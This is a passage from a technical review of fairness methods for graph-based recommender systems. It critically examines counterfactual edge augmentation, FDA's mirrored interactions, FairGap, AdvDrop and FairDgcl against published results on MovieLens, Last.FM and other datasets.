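With XSimGCL, for example, overall NDCG in New York rose as the gap widened, so at least one group's recommendations must have improved considerably. The published gaps don't show which group was ahead. If women received the added edges and ended up ahead, the figures imply that they scored about 9.5 while men stayed near 8.3, which would mean the search overshot.

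This error can easily happen when the groups are nearly equal, because the program uses the validation set to identify the worse-served group. A group that trails slightly there may be ahead on the test set. HMLET's test gap in New York was only 0.01 points before the edit, so there was almost nothing to correct. Leaving the graph unchanged when the validation gap is small would avoid much of this harm.

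The evidence on dataset size is harder to interpret. The two datasets where the method worked best have about a million interactions each, compared with 354,000 for Tokyo, 182,000 for New York and 44,000 for RentTheRunway. But they also had larger starting gaps, so the effects of size and starting gap can't be separated. RentTheRunway provides little evidence either way, because no model scored above about 1 out of 100 on it.

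A follow-up by the same five researchers, *Graph Augmentation for Intersectional Unfairness Mitigation* (Boratto, Fabbri and colleagues, 2026), extended the method to groups defined by two attributes at once, such as older women. It also used much larger and denser data, with up to 10 million interactions from the short-video dataset KuaiRec. The results still depended heavily on the model, and the models that benefited changed as the data became denser, so more data doesn't reliably make the method work.

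The follow-up also compared the method with a rival, ITFR, using LightGCN on all five datasets. Adding edges left a smaller gap than ITFR on three datasets and gave a higher NDCG on four. On the 10-million-interaction dataset, adding edges left a gap of 0.03 points, against 0.10 for ITFR, but its NDCG was lower, at 5.54 against 6.16.

It also tested whether the method does worse when the validation and test sets differ more. The correlation between that difference and the share of the fairness gain that carried over to the test set was −0.19. This supports the idea, but the correlation is too weak to predict whether a particular edit will succeed.

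The clustering explanation remains untested. The 2024 study didn't measure how clustered the worse-served users were in each dataset, and the success of the distance policy is only indirect evidence.

### Retraining other models on the edited graph

If the added edges really represent missing preferences, they should be useful to any recommender. Boratto and colleagues tested something close to this. They took one of the edited graphs for each dataset, usually the one with the best balance of fairness and accuracy, and trained seven other models on it from scratch. Two were graph models that use the graph only in training, and five were not graph models at all. These are the gender gaps on the two large datasets, for models trained on the original graph and on the edited one:

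| Model | Last.FM-1M | MovieLens-1M |
|---|---|---|
| UltraGCN | 3.00 → 4.13 | 1.80 → 2.07 |
| SVD-GCN-S | 2.78 → 3.49 | 0.56 → 1.19 |
| BPR | 3.78 → 4.12 | 1.73 → 2.16 |
| NeuMF | 3.37 → 3.55 | 1.84 → 1.84 |
| ENMF | 0.21 → 0.14 | 0.63 → 0.83 |
| EASE | 2.56 → 2.65 | 1.90 → 1.97 |
| DiffRec | 2.70 → 3.19 | 2.21 → 2.33 |

Boratto and colleagues call the overall effect negligible and inconsistent, which fairly describes the results on Foursquare and RentTheRunway, where the gaps started small and changed in both directions. On Last.FM and MovieLens, however, the gap grew in twelve of fourteen cases. The one decrease was for ENMF on Last.FM, where the model's NDCG was only about 1. Yet the same edited graphs had cut the gap from 3.17 to 1.03 for XSimGCL on Last.FM and from 1.78 to 0.03 for SGL on MovieLens.

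This is strong evidence against the assumption of missing interactions, at least in its literal form. If an added edge linked a woman to a film she would have liked, it should still be informative when another model learns from it. The results make more sense if the edges work as adjustments to one frozen model. The search finds edges that push that model's vectors in a useful direction, and there is no reason to expect a different model, with different vectors, to respond the same way.

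The test used only one edited graph per dataset, and Boratto and colleagues note that they didn't try retraining the graph models that had benefited from the edits. It is unclear, then, whether SGL would stay fair if a service retrained it on its own edited graph. Most services retrain their models regularly, so they would need to know this before adopting the method.

### What the validation labels contribute

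GNNUERS used the test labels to choose which edges to delete. Counterfactual graph augmentation uses the validation labels instead and keeps the test labels for the final measurement, so its test results are better evidence of how it would perform on users' future choices.

But the comparison with the unedited model still isn't equal. Both studies put about 70 per cent of each user's interactions in the training set, 10 per cent in the validation set and the most recent 20 per cent in the test set. The unedited model uses the validation set only to decide when to stop training, whereas the search uses it to decide which edges to add. For the average woman on MovieLens, this gives the search information about 14 or 15 films that the unedited model never learned from, and her interactions with those films are the closest in time to the ones in the test set.

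This information benefits women more than men, because the search uses the validation choices of both groups but can add edges only for women. Some of the added films could be the women's own validation films, since the candidates include every film missing from the training graph. The method would then partly be restoring withheld data, and only for women.

The failed transfer suggests this isn't the main explanation. If many of the new edges were women's real choices, other models should have benefited from training on them. The labels could still be guiding the search towards edges that happen to suit women's recent tastes.

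A few controls would show how much the labels matter. One is an ordinary LightGCN trained on the training and validation sets together, which is how a service would normally use its most recent data. Another is the frozen LightGCN with the women's validation films added to its graph. Neither study reports these comparisons, and without them the rise in LightGCN's NDCG from 12.54 to 13.00 can't be attributed entirely to choosing edges for fairness.

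A smaller complication is that, in the 2023 study, Boratto and colleagues removed an interaction from the validation or test set if an added edge matched it. Suppose a woman has two films in the test set, and the model ranks one first and the other fourteenth. Her NDCG@10 is 0.61. If the search adds the lower-ranked film as an edge, that film leaves the test set, and her score rises to 1 even if her list stays the same. The effect is much weaker for users with many test films, because a ten-item list can't hold them all. But it could matter for users with short histories, whom the method often targets.

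### Adding edges for individual users

Some users get poor recommendations without belonging to a worse-served gender or age group. *A Counterfactual Approach for Addressing Individual User Unfairness in Collaborative Recommender System*, by Baidya, Patra and Dash, adds edges for such users one at a time and needs no sensitive attribute. It edits the training data and retrains LightGCN, so the model isn't frozen. The procedure has five steps:

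1. Train LightGCN and select users who have a low NDCG on the training data or few interactions.
2. For each of these users, ask a second recommender, DualVAE, for items that the user hasn't interacted with, and temporarily add them to that user's history.
3. Train LightGCN on the altered data and measure the change in NDCG for that user and for all users together.
4. Keep the user as a candidate if either change is positive, and replace the temporary items with LightGCN's own new top predictions for that user.
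5. Add the new items for all the remaining candidates at once, then train LightGCN a final time.

Users with shorter histories receive more items. With the chosen settings, each user receives 10 × √(average history length / this user's history length) items. On the small MovieLens-100K dataset, the average training history is about 83 films, so a user with 20 films would receive about 20 more, and about half of that user's history would then be predicted by a model.

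The table compares ordinary LightGCN with the edited version, using NDCG@10.

| Dataset | All users | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 0.184 → 0.199 | 0.163 → 0.216 |
| Amazon Beauty | 0.026 → 0.065 | 0.008 → 0.024 |
| MovieLens-1M | 0.132 → 0.133 | 0.084 → 0.088 |

Candidates gained on all three datasets, and overall accuracy never fell. The screening step seems essential. On MovieLens-100K, it reduced 372 possible candidates to 27. When Baidya and colleagues skipped it and added plausible items for all 372, NDCG fell from 0.160 to 0.140 for the candidates and from 0.202 to 0.175 for everyone else.

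On MovieLens-100K, the 916 users who received no new edges still gained 7.5 per cent, which is surprisingly large given that the edit probably added only a few hundred edges to a graph of about 78,000. Part of this gain could be chance, because results can vary somewhat between training runs and the paper reports only single figures, with no measure of spread. The paper also describes only a training set and a test set, and doesn't state which one was used to choose the settings.

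The method is meant to reduce unfairness, but the paper doesn't report a measure of how unequal users' scores are. As a rough check, the difference between the average scores of all users and of candidates narrowed slightly on MovieLens-1M, from 0.049 to 0.045. On MovieLens-100K, the candidates overtook the other users. On Amazon Beauty, the difference more than doubled, from 0.018 to 0.041, because other users gained more than the candidates did.

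The paper also compares the method with four other fairness methods and reports that it did best for candidates in every case but one, NDCG@10 on MovieLens-1M. Its Amazon Beauty results contradict this, because DEE-KDE, a method that penalises unequal treatment of groups during training, scored higher for candidates on five of the six measures. Each method also had its own set of candidates, so the scores come from different people.

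## Generating mirrored interactions across groups

The edges from counterfactual augmentation helped one frozen model but rarely helped others. A researcher can instead add generated interactions to the training data, so that the recommender learns from them.

Rastegarpanah, Gummadi and Crovella (2019), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, added artificial users to the data of a matrix factorisation model without changing any real records. They chose the artificial users' ratings to improve a fairness measure picked in advance. These "antidote" ratings shift the item vectors, which changes the predictions for real users. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *FairRoad*, later developed another way of optimising antidote data.

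Chen and colleagues designed Fairness-aware Data Augmentation (FDA) to work with any vector-based recommender, without a predefined fairness measure. FDA keeps the real users and gives them synthetic preferences, which it copies with small changes from users of the other gender.

### Does training amplify the imbalance?

FDA is based on the view that recommenders learn group differences from the data and exaggerate them. To show this on MovieLens, Chen and colleagues counted how often men and women interacted with each film in the training data and computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions. They did the same for correct recommendations. BPR here is matrix factorisation trained with the BPR loss, and GCCF is the graph model.

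| Films compared | BPR | GCCF |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| Correct films in lists of 50 | 0.435 | 0.423 |
| Correct films in lists of 20 | 0.484 | 0.488 |

Part of this rise is a side effect of counting fewer films. Gerlach, Font-Clos and Altmann (2015), in *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails*, showed that two samples from the same distribution have a divergence above zero on average, because chance makes them differ. The excess shrinks as the samples grow, but slowly when many items are rare, as films usually are. Their approximation for entropy implies an excess of about

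(V/8) × (1/N₁ + 1/N₂),

where V is the number of distinct items and N₁ and N₂ are the sample sizes. Base-2 logarithms make the result 1.44 times as large.

Going by the published hit rates, the lists of 20 contain between 20,000 and 35,000 correct recommendations, while the training data contains 513,112 interactions. If there are 20,000 correct recommendations, three-quarters of them for men, and they cover 1,500 different films, the excess from small samples is about 0.07 in base 2, or a fifth of the rise. Even if they covered all 3,952 films, the excess would be about 0.19, just over half of the rise. For the training data it is below 0.01. These are rough estimates, but small samples probably explain only a modest part of the rise. *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts* (2023) also found the divergence robust when one text had 10,000 words and the other a different length.

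A larger part of the difference may come from the way a recommender picks a short list. Suppose men choose an action film 60 per cent of the time and a drama 40 per cent, while women do the reverse. The divergence between these profiles is only 0.03. If each list holds one film, the best choice is the action film for every man and the drama for every woman, and the divergence rises to 1. The lists exaggerate the difference even though the predictions of taste are accurate, so balancing the data isn't obviously the right response.

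*FairDgcl* (Wei Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), from a different team, cites the measurement as a sign that graph neural networks amplify unfairness. But matrix factorisation passes no messages and shows almost the same rise as GCCF, so message passing is an unlikely cause. Shuffling the gender labels among users and repeating the calculation would show how much divergence to expect by chance.

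### The two hypotheses

FDA's first hypothesis is that if a user in one group has clicked an item, a user in the other group should also click a similar item. The second is that if a user in one group hasn't clicked an item, a user in the other group shouldn't click a similar one.

Suppose a man has watched *Alien* but not *Notting Hill*, and a woman has watched *Amélie* but not *Die Hard*. The BPR loss already contains two real comparisons, that he prefers *Alien* to *Notting Hill* and that she prefers *Amélie* to *Die Hard*. FDA generates four more:

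| Hypothesis | For the woman | For the man |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Near-*Alien* above *Die Hard* | Near-*Amélie* above *Notting Hill* |
| Non-clicks | *Amélie* above near-*Notting Hill* | *Alien* above near-*Die Hard* |

Chen and colleagues describe the assumption in two quite different ways. In the weaker version, each preference is shared by somebody in the other group. That is almost certainly true already, since at least one of 1,700 women has surely watched something like *Alien*, and the method wouldn't need to invent a record. Their formulas use the stronger version, which covers every pair of a man and a woman, and the method can build fake records from any two real ones. The woman who receives near-*Alien* therefore needn't have shown any interest in science fiction.

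### What counts as a similar film

One could look for similar films by comparing their audiences, but Chen and colleagues consider this slow and inaccurate when most users have seen few of the items. They make a similar film by adding noise to the original film's vector:

ē = e + δ, with every entry of δ between −ε and ε.

With the recommender's vectors fixed, the program adjusts the noise δ to reduce the BPR loss on the fake records, so the final noise isn't random. It moves a liked film from a man's history towards the women paired with it, so that they appear to like it more, and moves a film in the non-click comparisons away from them.

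For example, let a woman's vector be (0.6, −0.2) and *Alien*'s be (0.1, 0.5). Her score for *Alien* is −0.04. If ε is 0.1, the most favourable noise changes the film's vector to (0.2, 0.4) and raises her score to 0.04. The new vector is still much closer to *Alien*'s than to those of her usual choices. In practice many women share the same noise, so it follows the average direction of their vectors.

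The bound ε sets how strong the assumption is. When ε is zero, the fake film is *Alien* itself, and FDA trains the model to predict that women like exactly what men like. When ε is very large, the fake film's vector could move so far from *Alien*'s that the two would hardly be similar.

Near-*Alien* has no title or node in the graph. It is only a vector in the loss, so FDA adds training comparisons without adding edges for message passing. GCCF still blends vectors over the recorded interactions, and every node keeps the same degree. Boratto and colleagues instead added edges to a frozen model, which changed the messages but not the training. FDA can affect messages only indirectly, by changing the vectors that training produces. Because FDA acts through the loss, it also works with models that don't use a graph.

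### The mask and the alternating updates

Too many fake records would swamp the real ones, so Chen and colleagues use a random mask to limit them. Each item v has a switch mᵥ that is 1 if the program selects its fake version and 0 otherwise, and the number of selected items can't exceed a set maximum. For the woman above, one of the four terms in the loss is

−ln σ([m × score(near-*Alien*) + (1 − m) × score(*Amélie*)] − score(*Die Hard*)).

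When m is 0, this is an ordinary BPR comparison. When m is 1, near-*Alien* replaces *Amélie*. *Amélie* still appears in another term, where near-*Notting Hill* may replace the film she hasn't watched. So FDA substitutes a fake item for a real one within each comparison.

Training alternates between two optimisations:

1. Hold the user and item vectors fixed, and adjust the noise to lower the loss on the fake records.
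2. Hold the noise fixed, select some fake items with the mask, and update the recommender on the mixture of real and fake records.

The program then returns to the first step, because the updated vectors need new noise. Chen and colleagues call this a bi-level optimisation. Both levels lower a ranking loss, and neither contains a fairness term, so any gain in fairness has to come from the altered data.

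On Last.FM, accuracy hardly fell as the limit rose from 10 to 60 per cent of the items. The best balance was at 30 per cent for BPR and 40 per cent for GCCF, or roughly 18,000 and 24,000 artists. For an attribute with more than two values, Chen and colleagues suggest making a fake record for each of the other groups. With five age bands, that would mean four fake records for every real one.

The loss could also have an effect independent of the fake records, because it pairs a woman's record with a man's and gives each two terms. Men supply about three-quarters of the interactions on MovieLens, so this pairing would give each woman's record about three times its usual weight relative to a man's, which is a form of resampling. Training with the same pairs and every switch at 0 would show how much of FDA's effect comes from this resampling.

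### Results on MovieLens and Last.FM

The table shows results for ten-item lists before and after FDA. The two list gaps, DP and EO, use the head-count formulas. DP is computed over all recommended items and EO over only the correct ones.

| Dataset and backbone | NDCG | DP | EO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, BPR | 0.249 → 0.223 | 0.654 → 0.613 | 0.716 → 0.697 |
| MovieLens, GCCF | 0.260 → 0.243 | 0.639 → 0.604 | 0.703 → 0.677 |
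| Last.FM, BPR | 0.129 → 0.127 | 0.637 → 0.560 | 0.664 → 0.594 |
| Last.FM, GCCF | 0.132 → 0.127 | 0.632 → 0.548 | 0.658 → 0.579 |

On Last.FM, FDA seems to offer a good trade-off between fairness and accuracy. With GCCF, DP fell by 13 per cent and NDCG by 4 per cent. On MovieLens, DP fell by only 6 per cent and NDCG by 7 per cent. Chen and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the datasets' sparsity and numbers of users.

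Accuracy fell less for longer lists. At 50 items, GCCF's hit rate on MovieLens rose slightly, from 0.406 to 0.408, while NDCG fell from 0.297 to 0.287. The lists therefore included about as many films that people wanted as before, but ranked them lower.

On MovieLens with ten-item lists, three fairness methods were more accurate than FDA, although Chen and colleagues report that all the other methods lost more accuracy than FDA. FDA on BPR had an NDCG of 0.2226, compared with 0.2287 for balanced neighbourhoods, 0.2262 for antidote users and 0.2241 for BPR with a penalty on DP. Those three methods left larger DP gaps, of about 0.65. Antidote users hardly changed DP and raised EO from 0.716 to 0.738. Chen and colleagues could test them only on MovieLens because the optimisation was too slow.

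Some of these competing methods were also weak. Adding a DP penalty to GCCF on MovieLens was meant to lower DP but raised it from 0.639 to 0.653, so outperforming that method doesn't prove much.

Chen and colleagues also tested each hypothesis separately. These are the results for GCCF with 20-item lists:

| Version | MovieLens NDCG | MovieLens DP | Last.FM NDCG | Last.FM DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
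| GCCF alone | 0.262 | 0.618 | 0.164 | 0.622 |
| Clicks only | 0.240 | 0.608 | 0.151 | 0.591 |
| Non-clicks only | 0.246 | 0.582 | 0.150 | 0.565 |
| Both | 0.249 | 0.579 | 0.158 | 0.545 |

Most of the improvement in DP came from the non-click hypothesis, which is odd. About 98 per cent of user–film pairs in the MovieLens training data have no click, as do nearly all pairs in Last.FM. If a man hasn't watched a film, the woman probably hasn't either, so copying his non-click to her gives the model hardly any information about men's tastes.

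Perhaps the noise slows training overall, or the equal weighting of the groups matters more than the copied preferences. A useful control would copy men's preferences to other men and women's to other women, with the same noise and mask. If DP fell just as much, mirroring across groups couldn't be the reason.

The size of the effect is also a little uncertain. For the full method with BPR on Last.FM, the main results give a DP of 0.554 for 20-item lists, while the test of the hypotheses gives 0.539. That difference is small compared with the overall fall from 0.624, but large enough to make comparisons between methods with similar scores less reliable.

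Chen and colleagues didn't report NDCG for each group, so these results don't show whether women's recommendations improved. The overall losses on MovieLens mean that at least one group's lists got worse.

### Real differences in taste

If men and women like different things, mirroring creates false records, and training on them makes the recommendations worse. *FairDgcl* raises this objection, arguing that users' varying preferences make such generated data unreliable.

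*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness for Recommender Systems* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) gives a related example from university admissions. Women had a lower admission rate at Berkeley because they tended to apply to departments that were harder to get into. Admitting more women simply to equalise the rates could be unfair to male applicants. Similarly, removing every effect of gender from recommendations may also remove preferences that users would want the system to respect.

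Chen and colleagues have a partial defence. The bounded noise keeps the fake items close to real ones, and the mask limits how many enter each update, so accuracy should not fall far. They also use EO to allow for natural differences in preference, and the fall in EO might seem to show that FDA made the lists more alike without overriding users' preferences.

 

But EO can also fall because the recommender stops recommending films that only one group likes. Suppose a film is a correct recommendation for six women and no men, so it contributes the maximum of 1 to the total. If FDA pushes it out of those six lists, it no longer adds to the total, and EO improves even though six women have lost a correct recommendation. Reporting which correct recommendations disappeared, and for whom, would show whether this happened.

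How serious the objection is depends on where the differences came from. Xu and colleagues, who later used FDA as a baseline for their edge-pruning method, mention men's preference for certain film genres as an example of possible unfairness in the data. That example seems doubtful, since preferring a film genre harms nobody. Job adverts are a more convincing example, since women may have clicked on fewer engineering posts because earlier systems rarely showed them any. FDA copies preferences the same way in both cases, since interaction records alone don't show why someone didn't click.

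### FairGap's counterfactual graph

*FairDgcl*'s lead author had earlier worked on *FairGap* (2024), which edits the recorded interactions instead of inventing counterparts. The method is based on the question of whether a user's interactions with an item would stay the same if the user's sensitive attributes were concealed. It generates a counterfactual graph meant to be free of those attributes' influence and learns the user and item vectors from it. A further mechanism continually promotes fairness during training. The paper also proves that learning from the counterfactual graph is unbiased in expectation, so its errors average out.

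*FairDgcl* classes FairGap as a reweighting method. A simple weighting scheme could produce such a graph. If 30 per cent of men and 10 per cent of women have watched a film, the overall rate with MovieLens's mix of users is 24.3 per cent. Giving each man's edge a weight of 0.81 and each woman's a weight of 2.43 brings both groups' average to that rate, as if gender had made no difference.

This scheme would face the same objection as FDA, because it treats the whole difference between 30 and 10 per cent as the influence of gender. Read literally, FairGap's question is narrower, because concealing a woman's gender from a service changes what the service shows her but not what she enjoys. An exact answer would be a graph that keeps her tastes and removes only the effects of being treated as a woman. Separating her tastes from those effects requires assumptions about how the data arose.

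*FairDgcl* compares FairGap with plain LightGCN on four datasets, using gender as the sensitive attribute. IJCAI-2015 contains shopping records from the online store Tmall. The NDCG column is for ten-item lists.

| Dataset | NDCG | Utility gap, 10 items | Utility gap, 20 items | Utility gap, 30 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 0.195 → 0.193 | 0.0315 → 0.0288 | 0.0304 → 0.0254 | 0.0295 → 0.0264 |
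| MovieLens-100K | 0.265 → 0.271 | 0.0102 → 0.0052 | 0.0076 → 0.0074 | 0.0074 → 0.0103 |
| Last.FM | 0.073 → 0.072 | 0.0085 → 0.0087 | 0.0112 → 0.0101 | 0.0109 → 0.0111 |
| IJCAI-2015 | 0.068 → 0.067 | 0.0006 → 0.0008 | 0.0009 → 0.0010 | 0.0009 → 0.0014 |

FairGap consistently narrowed the gap only on MovieLens-1M, by 9 to 16 per cent. If men were the better-served group there, as in other studies, the 20-item scores imply that women's NDCG rose from about 0.181 to 0.183 while men's fell from 0.211 to 0.208. On MovieLens-100K, the gap halved for 10-item lists but grew for 30-item lists. That dataset has only 943 users, so the halving could easily be due to chance. On the other two datasets, FairGap made little difference or slightly widened the gap.

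The changes in NDCG are small partly because Wei Chen's team tried to keep accuracy similar across the methods they compared. A stronger setting of FairGap might have closed more of the gap but reduced accuracy further.

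## Pruning edges that carry group information

FDA and FairGap alter the training data so that men's and women's records look more alike. Other methods look for interactions that reveal a user's group or reflect another bias, such as a film's popularity, and train the recommender on versions of the graph with fewer of these edges. The reasoning is that message passing spreads the information in these edges to many other users, so removing a few could have a wide effect.

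AdvDrop and FairDDA are both based on this reasoning but find the edges differently. AdvDrop learns which edges to drop without information about what the bias is. FairDDA uses each user's gender, and targets edges that matter less to a model trained to ignore gender than to an ordinary one.

### Does message passing spread group information?

Dai and Wang (2020), in *Say No to the Discrimination*, argued that graph structure and message passing can magnify discrimination already present in the data. Message passing between similar people makes their vectors encode their group, even if the model never sees the sensitive attribute. *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (2026) calls this effect "structural bias propagation", and FairDrop also tries to counter it. Wang, Chen and Zhao (2022), in *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Mitigating Sensitive Attribute Leakage*,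 found that harmless features can also become correlated with the sensitive attribute after propagation.

Lin, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *BeMap*, isolated the effect of message passing on the social network dataset Pokec-z. They trained two small neural networks, identical except that one used message passing, to predict a label for each person without seeing the sensitive attribute. They then froze the first layer of each network and trained a classifier to predict the sensitive attribute from its output. The classifier assigned everyone to the larger group when the network didn't use message passing, but with message passing it was much better at recognising members of the smaller group who were surrounded by other members of that group.

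This amplification depends on the graph. Assuming a simplified linear model and randomly generated graphs, Lin and colleagues proved that it occurs when people's neighbourhoods are unbalanced between groups. *FMP* (2022) likewise gives a sufficient condition for it on synthetic graphs.

Message passing can make gender easier to infer from a user's vector when the user's neighbours share that gender. Suppose one entry in the vectors averages 0.1 for men and −0.1 for women, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The difference of 0.2 is too small to tell men from women reliably. If message passing replaces each vector with the average of the vectors of 100 people of the same gender, the difference stays at 0.2 but the standard deviation falls to 0.1, so gender becomes easy to infer.

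Now suppose that men make up 77 of a man's 100 neighbours and 70 of a woman's. The averages become 0.054 and 0.040, a difference of 0.014. That is 14 per cent of the standard deviation, compared with 20 per cent at the start, so gender is harder to infer. A film graph is probably closer to this case, because many films have mixed audiences.

Wu, Hong and colleagues (2021) tested the claim on recommenders in *Learning Fair Representations for Recommendation*. They trained a matrix factorisation model and a graph model on MovieLens-1M, then tried to predict users' gender from the vectors. The table gives the AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation of men and women.

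| Vectors given to the classifier | Matrix factorisation | Graph model |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own vector | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Average over neighbours one step away | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Two steps away | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Three steps away | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The graph model revealed more about gender than matrix factorisation, but matrix factorisation revealed most of that information without passing any messages. The difference was even smaller on LastFM-360K, where the AUC was 0.57 for the graph model and 0.55 for matrix factorisation. The lower rows show that the information fades quickly with distance.

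The graph model also predicted ratings slightly better, which complicates the comparison. Tastes in film are correlated with gender, so a model that learns tastes better will usually reveal more about gender too. When Wu and colleagues filtered gender out of the graph model's vectors, the AUC fell to 0.50, but the rating error rose by about 6 per cent. *FairProp* (2026) describes the same difficulty for edges. An edge carries both useful information and group information, so correcting for group information disturbs the useful information.

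### AdvDrop's two views of the graph

AdvDrop, short for Adversarial Graph Dropout, is the method that Zhang, Ma and colleagues introduced in 2024 in *General Debiasing for Graph-based Collaborative Filtering via Adversarial Graph Dropout*. It gives each edge a bias score between 0 and 1, calculated from the starting vectors of the user and the item:

b(u, i) = σ(w · [eᵤ⁽⁰⁾, eᵢ⁽⁰⁾] + c)

The square brackets mean that the two vectors are joined end to end, and training adjusts the weights w and the constant c. A score of 1 is supposed to mean that the interaction is entirely due to bias, and a score of 0 that it reflects only the user's own preference. An edge can have different scores for messages from user to item and from item to user.

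The program uses these scores to draw two random subgraphs, or views. The "bias-aware" view keeps each edge with probability equal to its score, b, and the "bias-mitigated" view keeps it with probability 1 − b. An edge with a score of 0.8 therefore appears in the first view 80 per cent of the time and in the second 20 per cent. The draws are independent, so there is a 16 per cent chance that both views contain the edge and the same chance that neither does.

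Training alternates between two stages:

1. Hold the bias scores fixed and train the recommender on both views. The loss rewards it for ranking users' recorded interactions correctly in each view, and for giving each user and item similar vectors in both.
2. Hold the recommender fixed and adjust the bias scores to make the vectors from the two views as different as possible.

On the small Coat dataset, for example, the program trains the recommender for 7 passes, then the bias scores for 10, and repeats this until the results settle.

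Both stages use the same contrastive loss, which the first lowers and the second raises. For a user u with vectors zᵤ⁺ and zᵤ⁻ in the two views, it is

−ln [ exp(s(zᵤ⁺, zᵤ⁻)/τ) / Σ exp(s(zᵤ⁺, zᵥ⁻)/τ) ], with the sum over users v, including u.

Here s measures how similar two vectors are, and τ is a constant set to 0.1. Suppose a user's two vectors have a similarity of 0.9, and two other users' vectors each have a similarity of 0.7 to hers. The loss is then 0.24. If the similarity between her own two vectors drops to 0.7, the same as for the other users, the loss rises to 1.10. Items have a loss of the same form.

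AdvDrop is based on the idea that if a user's vector stays the same whichever edges the program keeps, it must reflect something all the edges share, which is more likely to be real taste than bias. But the largest differences between two parts of someone's history needn't come from bias. A person who likes both horror films and musicals would have very different vectors if the horror films went into one view and the musicals into the other. AdvDrop could then train the vectors to ignore a real difference in taste.

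The losses also don't determine which of the two views is biased. Swapping the views wouldn't change the ranking losses and would barely change the contrastive loss. A high score could therefore mark genuine preferences. This would make the scores misleading but wouldn't harm the recommender, because training treats both views alike.

AdvDrop prunes edges only during training, where pruning affects what the model learns. It then restores every edge and computes the final vectors for recommendation on the full graph.

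### What the learned mask adds

Zhang and colleagues tested AdvDrop against popularity bias on Yelp2018, a dataset of visits to local businesses. One test set resembled the training data, and the other had a different popularity distribution, so a model that relied on popular businesses would do badly on it. The table gives NDCG@20 for LightGCN, AdvDrop and two simpler versions of AdvDrop.

| Version | Similar popularity | Different popularity |
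|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | 0.0371 | 0.0028 |
| Random edge dropping | 0.0371 | 0.0027 |
| Random dropping with the contrastive loss | 0.0575 | 0.0060 |
| AdvDrop | 0.0608 | 0.0066 |

AdvDrop more than doubled LightGCN's score on the second test, although the score was still very low. Random dropping with the contrastive loss produced about 85 per cent of the gain on each test, and the learned bias scores added the rest.

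The learned scores mattered more on Yahoo, a dataset of ratings from 14,382 users. Random dropping with the contrastive loss reduced NDCG@3 from 0.610 to 0.561, while AdvDrop raised it to 0.617. Dropping edges in proportion to an item's popularity did slightly worse than random dropping, at 0.556. A learned mask can therefore help, but how much it helps varies widely between datasets.

The bias scores tracked popularity on their own. When Zhang and colleagues sorted items into four groups by popularity, the average score rose from each group to the next, and only the most popular group averaged above 0.5. This supports the intended interpretation of the scores, at least for popularity.

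### AdvDrop and user attributes

The gender test used the Coat dataset, which has only 290 users, 295 coats and 2,776 interactions. Its test ratings cover randomly selected coats, so they don't depend on which coats users chose to look at.

Zhang and colleagues measured "prediction bias" instead of a utility gap or a list gap. For each coat, they took the difference between the average predicted scores for male and female users, then averaged these differences over all coats. They did the same for coat attributes, comparing each user's predicted scores for coats of different colours and for men's and women's coats.

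| Model | NDCG@3 | User's gender | Coat's colour | Men's or women's coat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 0.473 | 0.102 | 0.175 | 0.091 |
| LightGCN | 0.499 | 0.420 | 0.589 | 0.468 |
| AdvDrop | 0.532 | 0.142 | 0.053 | 0.062 |
| AdvDrop with attribute information in the mask | 0.512 | 0.045 | 0.024 | 0.039 |
| CFC | 0.485 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.012 |

AdvDrop cut LightGCN's gender bias by two-thirds without using gender, and its recommendations were more accurate than LightGCN's. Giving the edge mask the attributes lowered the bias further. CFC, which trains filters to hide chosen attributes from a classifier, had the lowest prediction bias but was less accurate than LightGCN.

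Prediction bias is computed from raw predicted scores, so doubling every score would double the bias without changing a single recommendation. LightGCN's prediction bias for gender is four times that of matrix factorisation, but unless the two models' scores cover similar ranges, part of that gap may be a difference in scale. The gap is therefore weaker evidence that message passing amplifies bias than its size suggests.

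Low prediction bias isn't always desirable either. Someone shopping for a woman's coat should get higher scores for women's coats than for men's, but that difference counts as bias in the last column.

The Coat results also don't show what caused the improvement. The contrastive loss pushes different users' vectors apart, which could break up clusters of men and women even if edges were dropped at random. Zhang and colleagues tested random dropping on Coat, where it raised NDCG@3 to 0.516, but they reported only its accuracy. Comparing its prediction bias with AdvDrop's would show how much the learned mask contributed to fairness. They also acknowledge that adversarial training can be unstable and that AdvDrop needs more computation.

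### Training a mask against a gender classifier

*FairDgcl* has a similar design but uses each user's gender. Wei Chen and colleagues train a small neural network to decide which edges to drop, based on the current user and item vectors. A second network reconstructs the graph to produce another view. A classifier learns to predict gender from users' vectors in the two views, while the two networks learn to make it fail. As in AdvDrop, a contrastive loss keeps each user's two vectors similar.

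On MovieLens-1M with ten-item lists, *FairDgcl* raised NDCG from 0.195 to 0.213 and reduced the utility gap from 0.0315 to 0.0176. If men were the better-served group, women's NDCG rose from about 0.172 to 0.201 and men's from about 0.203 to 0.218, so the gap narrowed without lowering accuracy for either group. FairDrop, which drops edges by a fixed group-based rule, left the gap at 0.0313 in the same test and slightly reduced accuracy.

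These gains can't all come from removing gender information. On Last.FM, NDCG rose by 44 per cent, from 0.073 to 0.105, far more than one would expect from a fairness edit. The contrastive loss probably accounts for much of the increase, as it did for AdvDrop on Yelp2018.

Wei Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that fooling the classifier limits the utility gap. In one step, they replace the difference in predicted gender between the groups with the difference in recommendation quality, but they give no reason to treat the two as equal. A model could hide gender completely and still give women worse recommendations, for example because their tastes are harder to predict.

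### How FairDDA scores an edge

FairDDA, or Fairness-aware Dual Data Augmentation, is the full name of the edge-pruning method by Xu and colleagues. It uses three sets of vectors:

- Accuracy-trained vectors come from an ordinary LightGCN.
- Biased vectors come from a model trained to predict users' gender.
- Debiased vectors should keep users' preferences but contain no information about gender, and the final recommendations use these.

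The method assumes that an interaction is "sensitive" if the debiased model ranks the item lower for that user than the accuracy-trained model does. To make the two models comparable, it measures each item's score relative to the user's other items:

r(u, i) = σ(xᵤ · xᵢ) − the average of σ(xᵤ · xⱼ) over all items j that u has interacted with

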